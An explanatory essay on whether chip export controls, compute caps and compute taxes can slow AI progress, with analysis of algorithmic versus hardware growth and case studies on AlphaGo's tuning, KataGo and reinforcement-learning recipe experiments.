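# Whether chip restrictions and compute taxes can slow AI progress, and how better hardware produces better software

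## What computing power does in AI development

Developers build today's artificial intelligence systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, by feeding data through specialised chips, whose calculations gradually adjust the model until it does well at its task. This takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, and people in the field call the computing power required "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the methods that determine what the chips do with the data).

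Governments take a particular interest in compute because it is a physical good, unlike datasets and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Officials can count chips, sellers can withhold them, the data centres that house them use conspicuous amounts of power, and a few firms dominate the key steps of making them. Sastry and colleagues list the overall pace of AI progress among the things a government could try to change through compute, but they also warn that progress in algorithms and hardware threatens any such policy.

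Governments have three main instruments for making chips scarcer or more expensive. An export control bans, or requires a licence for, the sale of certain chips, or the machines that make them, to buyers in named countries. A compute cap legally limits the operations an actor may perform or the hardware it may hold. A compute tax applies to AI chips or data centres (a stock tax) or to their use (a flow tax). The three affect small and large projects differently, and only export controls have a real track record, since the United States already uses them against China.

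### Operations, speed and training runs

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures an amount of computing work by counting individual steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast hardware can do that work. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations per second.

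A training run is one complete process of fitting a model to data. Its size in FLOP is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that speed the chips reach, times the run's length in seconds. The largest runs at any given time are called frontier runs. The largest known run in mid-2026 trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips.

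A single H100 running at peak speed would need about 16,000 years for that. A hundred thousand of them, running at 35% of peak speed, would need about five and a half months. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At 35% of peak speed, it could repeat the run in eleven days. Up to a point, then, a developer with few chips can still finish a large run by taking longer, unless the law limits the number of operations.

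### Where a laboratory's chips go

AI companies use their chips for three purposes. The first is the final training run, which produces the model they release. The second is running experiments, mostly smaller than the final run, to test whether a new method or data mix works before committing a large budget to it. The third is serving users, because every chatbot answer also takes computation, called inference.

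Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the company's share prospectus. Tom's Hardware itself estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion.

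In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest included spending on experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that OpenAI never released.

Compute for the final training run can fall while compute for the rest of the research rises. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Edelman, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) think GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

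The same chips can largely do all three jobs. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the company says customers already want more compute than it has. A laboratory that loses access to chips can therefore choose whether to train a smaller model, run fewer experiments, or turn customers away and lose the revenue that would have paid for more chips.

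### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers can build a better model by using more compute or better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute, and it is usually measured by the compute saved. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because much of the saving may come from better training data, which are not algorithms.

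Suppose a model reaches a certain score on a test after a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, a developer with better methods reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 4, because the old methods need four times as much compute to reach that score.

If the developer uses the full 10²⁵ FLOP with the new methods, the resulting model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This larger number is its effective compute, the physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If the developer has also bought more hardware and can do a training run five times as large, effective compute rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twenty times the starting point, a factor of four from software multiplied by a factor of five from hardware.

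Real gains can be large. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of the compute, a thirty- to fortyfold gain in efficiency. This saving was possible only after someone had trained BERT.

Effective compute assigns each improvement a single multiplier, although an improvement may be worth more in a large run than in a small one. Epoch AI's own economic model of AI, *GATE* (2025), relies on the concept and lists this simplification among its limitations.

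The multiplier's growth rate is much less certain than the figures for hardware. In an analysis of training times, Epoch AI used 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product), is about 10x a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. An interval that wide suggests that the data and the methods of measurement are weak.

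### How fast training compute grows, and why

The compute behind frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown roughly ten thousandfold over the whole period. This growth rate is the baseline for judging any restriction. If nothing else differs, a developer with half the compute of the frontier is where the frontier was about five months earlier.

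Training compute is growing because companies spend more, each dollar buys faster hardware, and training runs last longer. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a frontier run rises 3.5x a year. That figure already includes the growth in run length, which Epoch AI puts at 1.4x a year, because a longer run on the same chips costs more. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives growth of about 2.5x a year in spending per day of training.

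| Source of growth | Factor per year | Data from | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending per day of training | 2.5x | derived from the cost and length of runs | 55% |
| Better price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) | 1.49x | 2023–2025 | 24% |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | since 2020 | 20% |
| Product of the three | 5.2x | | |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so that factors that multiply can be added, and they total less than 100% because of rounding. The product is very close to the measured 5x, closer than the data give reason to expect. The figures cover different periods, and the price-performance figure includes all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data, at their advertised speeds, whether or not they were used in a frontier run.

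Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 by counting chips instead of dollars. Total training compute grew 4.2x a year, while the number of chips in a run grew 1.7x, the speed of each chip 1.4x and the length of runs 1.5x. Longer runs account for more of the growth in this breakdown, about a third, but the number of chips again accounts for the most. Company accounts are consistent with this. Compute spending across all uses has been growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

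A tax on chips would work most directly against price-performance, which improves in jumps. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% growth a year (90% interval 36% to 66%) averages a nearly flat stretch from 2023 to mid-2024 and a later period when price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. New chips cost more than old ones, but their speed has risen much faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast.

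Training runs may soon stop getting longer, even without restrictions. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Without the contribution from longer runs, growth in frontier training compute would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. A given shortage of compute causes a longer delay when growth is slower, so a developer with half the frontier's compute would then be six and a half months behind instead of five.

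### Two routes from scarce chips to slower AI

Scarcer chips could slow AI directly by making training runs smaller. If a restriction halves a lab's compute once, and the lab's stock of chips then grows as fast as everyone else's, the lab stays about five months behind.

A chip shortage also slows progress indirectly, by limiting experiments. A laboratory with fewer chips tests fewer ideas and finds fewer improvements, so its algorithms improve more slowly. This loss can compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortage reduces a laboratory's algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 2.5x. After one year, its methods are worse than they would have been by a factor of 1.2, which is hardly noticeable. After four years the factor is 2.1, about as much as the laboratory would have lost if its chips had been halved.

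How much growth could be lost this way depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If compute grows 5x a year and software 3x, software supplies about 40% of the growth in effective compute, again on a logarithmic scale. With Ho's estimate of 10x for software, the share is nearly 60%, and across his whole interval it ranges from 30% to about 70%.

The effect of a chip shortage also depends on which companies face it. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning what works from publications and rumours, or by training on the output of its rivals' models. Under an export control against one country, leading companies elsewhere can keep working, and companies in that country can still imitate some of their results. A tax paid by every developer would slow the leading companies as well.

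If algorithmic progress comes mainly from experiments, which require chips, a chip restriction slows software as well as hardware, and the delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts. The restriction has little effect on algorithmic progress if that progress comes mainly from clever researchers, so the delay stays close to what smaller training runs alone would cause.

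## Which training runs a restriction makes harder

Even if better software depends on experiments, a chip restriction slows software progress only if it makes those experiments harder to run. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, argued about this in June 2023 under John Wentworth's post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (2023).

Wentworth's post compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast training compute grows. A group at OpenAI had measured how much compute leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2020 needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. Better methods cut that amount 44-fold in about seven years, halving it every 16 months. Compute in the largest training runs had meanwhile been doubling every 3.4 months, so scaling looked much faster. By 2023, newer estimates were about nine months for algorithms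 and ten for compute. Wentworth also counted recent gains in language models, such as better prompting, and concluded that software was now improving faster than compute was growing.

The ten-month figure was too high. A commenter who had worked on the estimates gave five to six months, and Epoch AI's current figure is 5.2 months. But the argument about restrictions depends only on software supplying a large share of progress, even if software doesn't improve faster than scaling.

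### The argument from small runs

A reader asked whether the post made restrictions on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) less relevant. One answer was that people underestimate how much better hardware helps software, with the many configurations DeepMind tried for its Go program AlphaGo as the example. A commenter then objected that this changed little for GPU restrictions, because software improvement takes "lots of relatively small runs rather than one relatively big run". Step by step, the objection is:

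1. Researchers improve software through many small training runs.
2. GPU restrictions, as people usually propose them, block only large runs.
3. GPU restrictions therefore leave software progress alone.

If compute grows 5x a year and software improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. Suppose a government freezes the size of the largest run and software keeps improving at the same rate. Effective compute then grows 3x a year, and progress that would have taken one year takes about two and a half.

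In the thread under Wentworth's post, a commenter imagined a tax on all new hardware capable of training neural networks, set to cancel every improvement in performance. A dollar would then buy no more computation next year than it does today, whatever the size of the run. The commenter asked whether this would slow the growth of small runs too, and the answer was yes. The commenter conceded that measures that raise the price of chips or reduce their supply could work in general, but said most of the proposals they had heard of were of another kind.

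### What the proposals would limit

That was a fair description of the proposals, and it still is for caps on training runs. Sastry and colleagues advised governments in 2024 to leave small-scale computing out of any controls, partly to protect privacy. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four give numerical thresholds above which training runs would be banned, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the two 10²⁷ limits would allow a run about twice that size.

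Some of the proposals also limit computing speed, and therefore hardware. One caps it at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and another at 10²⁰, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Below the bans, developers usually need a licence or have to accept monitoring, and the threshold for this can be very low, at 16 H100s in one proposal.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². By its estimate, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, though at 35% of the peak speed given earlier, they would take three weeks. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three times the proposed limit. A cap this low would stop many of a large laboratory's experiments as well as its final training runs.

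The drafters do not expect the cap to be enough, so they would also restrict research on algorithms directly. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, their reason is that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years.

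Forethought, a research organisation, thinks this overstates how quickly software would erode a cap. Many software improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the compute used. An example is Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 finding on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Forethought cites an estimate that Chinchilla's rule barely improves efficiency over the older rule at 10²⁰ FLOP but improves it tenfold or more at frontier scale. A developer barred from training at frontier scale cannot get most of that gain, even after reading the paper. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training (the long first stage of training on text) to scale-dependent innovations.

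A cap can therefore slow software progress even if it restricts no small experiments. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, partly because researchers can test an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate, so they may still find improvements that they are not allowed to use in full. The measurements also cover only pre-training. Forethought thinks later stages of training probably depend on scale too, but says the evidence is not conclusive.

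### One research programme under four restrictions

The four restrictions are a compute cap on the operations in one training run, a compute cap on the hardware an organisation holds, export controls, and compute taxes. Export controls cut the supply of hardware to a whole country.

A hypothetical laboratory has 20,000 H100s running at 35% of peak speed. It plans 100 small experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each and one large run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The experiments together use as much compute as the large run, so each half of the programme takes about five and a half months, for a total of eleven. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each experiment costs $1.6 million and the large run costs $160 million.

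This test caps each run at 10²⁵ FLOP and hardware at 10,000 H100s. The supply cut leaves the laboratory with half its chips. The tax doubles the cost of every hour of chip use.

| Restriction | A small experiment | The large run | What the laboratory can finish in eleven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6 million | $160 million | 100 experiments and the full run |
| At most 10²⁵ FLOP per run | no change | illegal; a run a tenth the size is legal | 190 experiments and a run a tenth the size |
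| At most 10,000 H100s held | legal, with half the chips to share | legal, but takes eleven months by itself | 50 experiments and a half-size run, or 100 experiments alone, or the full run alone |
| National supply cut | as above, and chips cost more | as above, and chips cost more | the same choices, or more if it outbids other buyers |
| Tax that doubles the cost of use | $3.2 million | $320 million | the same choices on the old budget, or everything for $320 million more |

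Only the limit per run fits the 2023 argument. This limit may even speed up the search for better methods, because the laboratory still has all its chips and can no longer spend half their time on the large run. If it uses the freed time for research, it runs 190 experiments instead of 100. Some of the extra 90 will be less useful than the first hundred, since researchers presumably test their best ideas first, and a laboratory without a new flagship model may earn less and buy fewer chips the following year. Even so, a cap on large runs could work against a regulator who wants to slow software progress.

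With the other three restrictions, the laboratory decides what to give up. It could protect the large run, because that produces the model it sells. The full run would then occupy every remaining chip for eleven months, so a restriction meant to stop giant models would stop only the small experimental runs. A laboratory that expects more from better methods would postpone the large run instead. Real laboratories would probably cut both, in proportions that would have to be determined empirically.

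The restrictions also differ in whom they affect. Suppose a university group has $16 million for compute, enough for ten of the small experiments. Neither the limit per run nor the limit on hardware affects the group. The tax cuts it to five experiments. A supply cut might leave it with none if richer companies outbid it for the remaining chips.

A supply cut does not rule out any particular run. DeepSeek trained V3 under US export controls, and Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Two thousand of these chips could do that in about eight weeks. The figure excludes earlier experiments, which a shortage might have hurt more.

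The tax in the table is harsher than the one in the LessWrong thread, which would offset falls in the price of compute. Under an offsetting tax, the laboratory could still run this year's programme at this year's prices. In later years, its budget would buy the same 100 experiments and the same large run, instead of the bigger programme that cheaper compute would have allowed.

### Large clusters, rented chips and old chips

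The table assumes that an inspector can recognise a training run. But the laboratory might run its 100 experiments at the same time in one data centre, with 200 chips for each. Together they would take the same five and a half months as the large run and use about as much electricity. An inspector who only counts chips or reads the power meter cannot tell these experiments from the large run. Inspectors can therefore enforce a limit on hardware by counting chips, but to enforce a limit on each run they also need some record of what the chips are doing.

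Developers could also disguise a large run as a series of smaller ones. They could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, save it, and then train it further in nine more runs of the same size. To prevent this, a regulator has to add up the operations from every run used to train a model. The 2025 draft treaty also limits further training of existing models. Its drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them free to download. Governments cannot get those back, so the draft bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train such models further.

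Sastry and colleagues describe a way to build the distinction into the hardware. Chips inside an authorised group would exchange data at full speed, but their connections to chips outside it would be very slow. With groups of 200, the laboratory could run all its experiments as before, but it could not efficiently join 20,000 chips for the large run. One group running for a year would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative, and nobody has shown that they would withstand tampering. Even mechanisms that withstood it would limit only the size of runs, so small experiments would still be unrestricted.

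Renting weakens limits on how many chips a laboratory can hold more than it weakens other restrictions. Our laboratory could keep 10,000 chips, rent another 10,000 from a cloud provider, and carry out its programme on schedule. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could enforce a limit on each customer's total use, with governments writing the rules because companies that earn money from every hour have a reason to allow too many. Unless providers pool their records, a customer might still get around the limit by splitting its work among them. This is easy with 100 separate experiments but hard with one large run, because the run's chips have to exchange data constantly. If a supply cut keeps chips out of its country, a laboratory can rent chips located abroad. A tax on chips is harder to avoid by renting at home, since the provider pays it and passes on at least part of it,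 but a laboratory can look for a provider abroad.

The tax proposed in the thread applied only to new hardware, so the hypothetical laboratory could complete its whole programme on chips it already owns without paying the tax. If it wants four times as much compute each year, which is how fast Anthropic's spending has grown, those chips will supply a quarter of what it needs after one year and a sixteenth after two. If it runs only 100 small experiments a year, it can continue until the chips wear out.

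The tax would still affect owners of old chips to some extent. When new chips become more expensive, buyers bid up the price of used and rented ones, so a lab that uses its old chips for experiments gives up the higher rent it could have charged. A company may ignore that lost income while it has money and wants the results. An annual levy on all chips held, a charge on their use, or a cap that makes owners give up any excess hardware would reach old chips directly. An export control doesn't affect chips already in the country, so a buyer who expects one can stock up.

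## AlphaGo and the number of experiments behind a result

Taxes and supply cuts make all experiments more expensive, which slows software progress if researchers give up experiments that would have worked. The LessWrong commenter who brought up AlphaGo said that DeepMind, the London laboratory that built it, tried "something like 17 different configurations" in training before one worked, and might never have run the experiment if each configuration had cost twice as much.

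The commenter cited no source. Two papers by AlphaGo's developers describe much trial and error, some of which took so many resources that the team looked for a more efficient method. But neither mentions the number 17 or a string of failures before the first success.

### What there was to tune

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A position typically offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo examines a small selection, as Silver, Huang and colleagues explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). One neural network, the policy network, is trained first on human games and suggests moves worth considering. Another, the value network, estimates who is winning. AlphaGo also plays positions out to the end using quick, crude moves, a process called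 a rollout, and averages the result with the value network's estimate.

The main policy network took about three weeks to train on 50 GPUs, plus a day to improve through games against itself. The value network took another week on the same number of GPUs. The total is about 1,450 GPU-days, excluding the computing needed to generate the practice games.

The team then had to find out which combination of parts played best. AlphaGo reached an Elo rating of 2,890 with equal weight on the value network and the rollouts, compared with 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. On the Elo scale, a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning.

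Some results would have been hard to guess. One version of the policy network predicted expert moves better than the version DeepMind used in its matches, and won 69% of games against it when neither searched ahead. In the full program it won only 5% of games, presumably because it took 55 milliseconds to assess a position instead of 5, so the program had time for far fewer positions.

Silver and colleagues report results for seven policy networks that differ in size or in the information they receive about the board. None looks like a failure, since even the least accurate one in their table predicted 47.6% of expert moves, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so DeepMind may have abandoned many configurations that appear in neither paper.

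The number may come from DeepMind's version numbers, though this is a guess. The 2016 paper described version 13, and version 18 played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, so seventeen versions came before it. If the guess is right, the commenter misremembered what the number meant, because AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in October 2015.

### Automatic tuning before the Lee Sedol match

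*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the better evidence on how many things DeepMind tried. They tuned the numbers that govern how AlphaGo plays once its networks are trained, such as the weight on rollouts or how readily the search explores neglected moves. Their work didn't cover the training of the networks, because the team already had reliable ways to tune that.

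To test a setting, DeepMind had AlphaGo use it in games against a version with fixed settings and counted the wins. At first, the team varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value. A game took about 20 minutes, and testing one value took 400 GPUs 6.7 hours. Tuning six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days, or about 3,300 GPU-days, more than twice what it took to train the published networks. Testing every combination of the six settings would have taken twelve years on the same GPUs.

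Chen and colleagues say they turned to Bayesian optimisation because testing settings took so many resources. A statistical model predicts the win rate of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program tests the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, updates the model and repeats. A setting with a mediocre predicted win rate can still be worth testing if the prediction is very uncertain. Because the model combines evidence from all the tests, each test can be less precise, and the team cut the number of games per test from 1,000 to 50.

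A test of 50 games would take about 20 minutes on the same 400 GPUs. The team expected to find good settings within "a few hundred steps", and a search of 300 tests would take about four days, half as long as the one-at-a-time search. It could also vary all the settings together, which mattered because the best values depended on one another. The search found some combinations that a person adjusting one or two settings by hand could not have found.

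The team repeated this throughout AlphaGo's development. In two rounds before the Lee Sedol match, tuning the search raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. If the two gains add up, the tuned program would beat one with neither about three times in four. Tuning how AlphaGo divides its thinking time among moves gave a 66.5% win rate against a version that spent 30 seconds on each move. (The paper's abstract attributes the 66.5% to tuning before the match in general, but the detailed results attribute it to the use of time.) The fast versions that generated training games gained more from tuning, between 129 and 300 Elo points.

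Tuning also changed AlphaGo's design. From version to version, the optimiser put more weight on the value network and less on rollouts, and the team eventually dropped rollouts. When DeepMind moved AlphaGo from GPUs to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, the program immediately became much stronger, but the old settings no longer suited it. Retuning brought further large gains, though Chen and colleagues give no figure. Those gains came partly from adapting to the new chips, so not all of them would have carried over to the old ones.

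The commenter was therefore right that AlphaGo's strength depended on many trials, and 17 is far too low a count if it is meant to include tests of settings. But each round of tuning started from a program that already worked. When the trials began to need too much computing power, DeepMind reduced the amount they needed and continued.

### Seventeen tries at twice the price

The comment's reasoning could still hold for some other discovery. If each configuration independently has a 1 in 17 chance of working, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − (16/17)ⁿ, which is 64% for 17 tries. If the price doubles and the budget stays the same, the laboratory can afford only eight tries, and its chance of success falls by about two-fifths, to 38%.

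One success on the seventeenth try says little about the true odds, so it is worth seeing how much the answer depends on them.

| Chance that a single try works | At least one success in 17 tries | At least one success in 8 tries | Part of the original chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 98% | 83% | 85% |
| 1 in 17 | 64% | 38% | 60% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% | 15% | 51% |

A higher price hardly matters for an idea that will probably work soon anyway. It nearly halves the chances of a long shot.

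Real tries also influence one another. If researchers start with their best ideas, the tries they give up are the least promising. Suppose the first eight tries each have a 1 in 10 chance of success and the other nine each have a 1 in 48 chance. The chance of at least one success in seventeen tries is again 64%, but the chance in the first eight is now 57%, so the price rise does little harm. If researchers instead learn from their failures, later tries are more likely to succeed. With eight tries at 1 in 48 followed by nine at 1 in 10, the chance of at least one success is 67% for the full series and only 16% for the first eight.

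AlphaGo looks more like the second case. Chen and colleagues gave the team developing the next version the settings they had found and what they had learned about which ones mattered. According to Okun, who reported from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, earlier versions also supplied all the training data for the version that beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017, by playing games against themselves. When each version builds on earlier ones, a delay to one delays all the later ones.

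The fixed budget is the weakest assumption. DeepMind belonged to Google, which could presumably have paid double for a project it cared about. A poorer laboratory could wait, because with price-performance improving 49% a year, a doubled price returns to its old level after about 21 months, unless an offsetting tax rises to prevent this. If the restriction is a supply cut and the laboratory can't buy more chips, it can still make all 17 tries, but they take twice as long.

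Laboratories can also shrink their tests, as DeepMind did when it went from 1,000 games per test to 50. Even if the price of compute had doubled, each test would have cost a tenth as much as before. Smaller tests are noisier, though. A win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 over 1,000. Fifty games are enough to detect an improvement of 13 points but not one of 2, unless a statistical model combines many tests. A laboratory that has already made its tests as small as it can has to offset the next price rise in some other way.

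### KataGo and the cost of going first

Three years after the Lee Sedol match, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street presented KataGo, a program that reached superhuman strength on modest hardware. Its main training run used about 27 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, which had needed about 74 GPU-years on the same kind of chip. DeepMind's own AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns only by playing against itself, had used about 41 TPU-years for Go.

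The fiftyfold saving came quickly, but it built on the expensive runs, because KataGo is an improved AlphaZero. Wu kept AlphaZero's basic training loop, its way of adding random moves to the search, and the size of its final network. He took the practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it during training from Leela Zero, a public project that also reproduced DeepMind's work. He measured KataGo's progress in games against Leela Zero and ELF, which also took large computing budgets to train.

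According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation to tune AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, and then used the same settings for AlphaZero. DeepMind ran that search once, and everyone who built on the published method benefited.

KataGo shows that a follower can repeat a discovery on a small budget, but it leaves open whether someone with Wu's budget could have made this one without DeepMind. Wu revived several ideas from earlier Go programs, and he reports that people using his code reached strong amateur level on a single GPU within days. A small laboratory might therefore have seen that learning from self-play was promising. But those people were using the improved method, and they knew, as nobody did in 2015, that it led to superhuman play if they kept going.

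Wu also ran experiments to find out what each of his improvements contributed. He did ten shorter training runs of about two days each, removing or changing one component in each run. If these used as many GPUs as the main run, they took about as much computing in total as the main run did. He found that each improvement sped up learning by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, or about 9 when multiplied together. He attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering. He also thinks that 9 is too low, because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs stopped. Three of them had shown little effect early on, so Wu might have discarded them if a smaller budget had limited him to half-day tests.

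He also writes that he lacked the resources for longer comparison runs or an exact reproduction of ELF or AlphaZero. If compute had been twice as expensive, a well-funded amateur project could still have afforded his main run, while AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years would have cost as much as 82 did before. A restriction that applies to everyone therefore mostly burdens whoever is first to produce a result.

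The saving did not end the demand for chips. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's original run took 513 GPU-days and that its later, stronger networks took more than 15,000, about 29 times as much. Other games also need their own tests. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model, but cautions that a way of dividing computation that suits Go may not suit chess.

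### Trial runs behind language-model recipes

Researchers who train language models also choose among many options by trial and error, and a few now publish how much computing this takes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop one recipe for reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems, here mostly mathematical ones, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The same stage took about 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, on older chips.

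The researchers began with trials of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some of the options made training unstable beyond that point, and ran the stable ones for longer. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed its eight components one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. One run per component comes to 128,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained a model with the full recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours. All eight components already existed, and the researchers used the compute to find out which of them work and which work together.

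Small trials sometimes gave misleading results. Training on small batches of problems worked better at first, but large batches overtook it later. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision made little difference to the full recipe on a small model but helped on a larger one. A laboratory with only enough compute for the smallest trials would have made some wrong choices.

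But Khatri and colleagues also found a way to learn more from short runs. They fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's progress, which gives separate estimates of how fast a method improves and the ceiling it is approaching. For stable recipes, a curve fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including in the run of 100,000 GPU-hours. This does for language models roughly what the 50-game tests did for AlphaGo. The saving is smaller, though, because researchers still have to complete half of the long run, and progress in the first 1,500 GPU-hours was too irregular to use.

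*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models trained to carry out multi-step tasks, includes a count of runs. The main experiments covered 18 combinations of conditions at six points each, all repeated with three different random starting values, for a total of 324 runs averaging about 100 GPU-hours each. The whole study took about 61,000 GPU-hours, of which failed runs, pilots and calibration used only about 1,000.

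Most of the 324 runs measured how results change with the amount of data, and a disappointing result is as useful for that as any other. This makes them very different from sixteen failures and a success. But studies of this kind start from methods that already train successfully, so they cannot show how many attempts it takes to invent one. Frontier laboratories do not publish such counts, and their research budgets cover many innovations at once.

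If chip time had cost twice as much, Khatri and colleagues could have bought about 200,000 GPU-hours with the same money. That would have been enough for the eight component tests and 18 of the early trials, but not the final run. They would probably have found much the same recipe, but they wouldn't have known whether it still worked at 100,000 GPU-hours.

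## How much past software progress depended on hardware

The trials behind AlphaGo and ScaleRL show that some discoveries took a lot of compute. It is harder to tell how much overall software progress would have happened on slower or more expensive chips. Researchers have measured a related quantity, the compute that better methods save, and people often treat those measurements as the answer.

### Measuring what better methods save

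Measuring algorithmic progress requires a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's image-recognition study, which found the 44-fold saving, used AlexNet's accuracy. For language models, researchers usually fix the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of unfamiliar text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

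Estimates like this come from lists of published models, not from experiments. One of two approaches Ho describes in his essay for Epoch AI is to find models of similar ability and fit a line to their compute use over time. There are few such models, so the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

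The other approach fits an equation relating performance to compute and date. Ho's equation assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. He now calls this clearly false, and says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate. The main estimates for pre-training run from 3x to 16x a year, and their error ranges together span about 1.1x to 300x.

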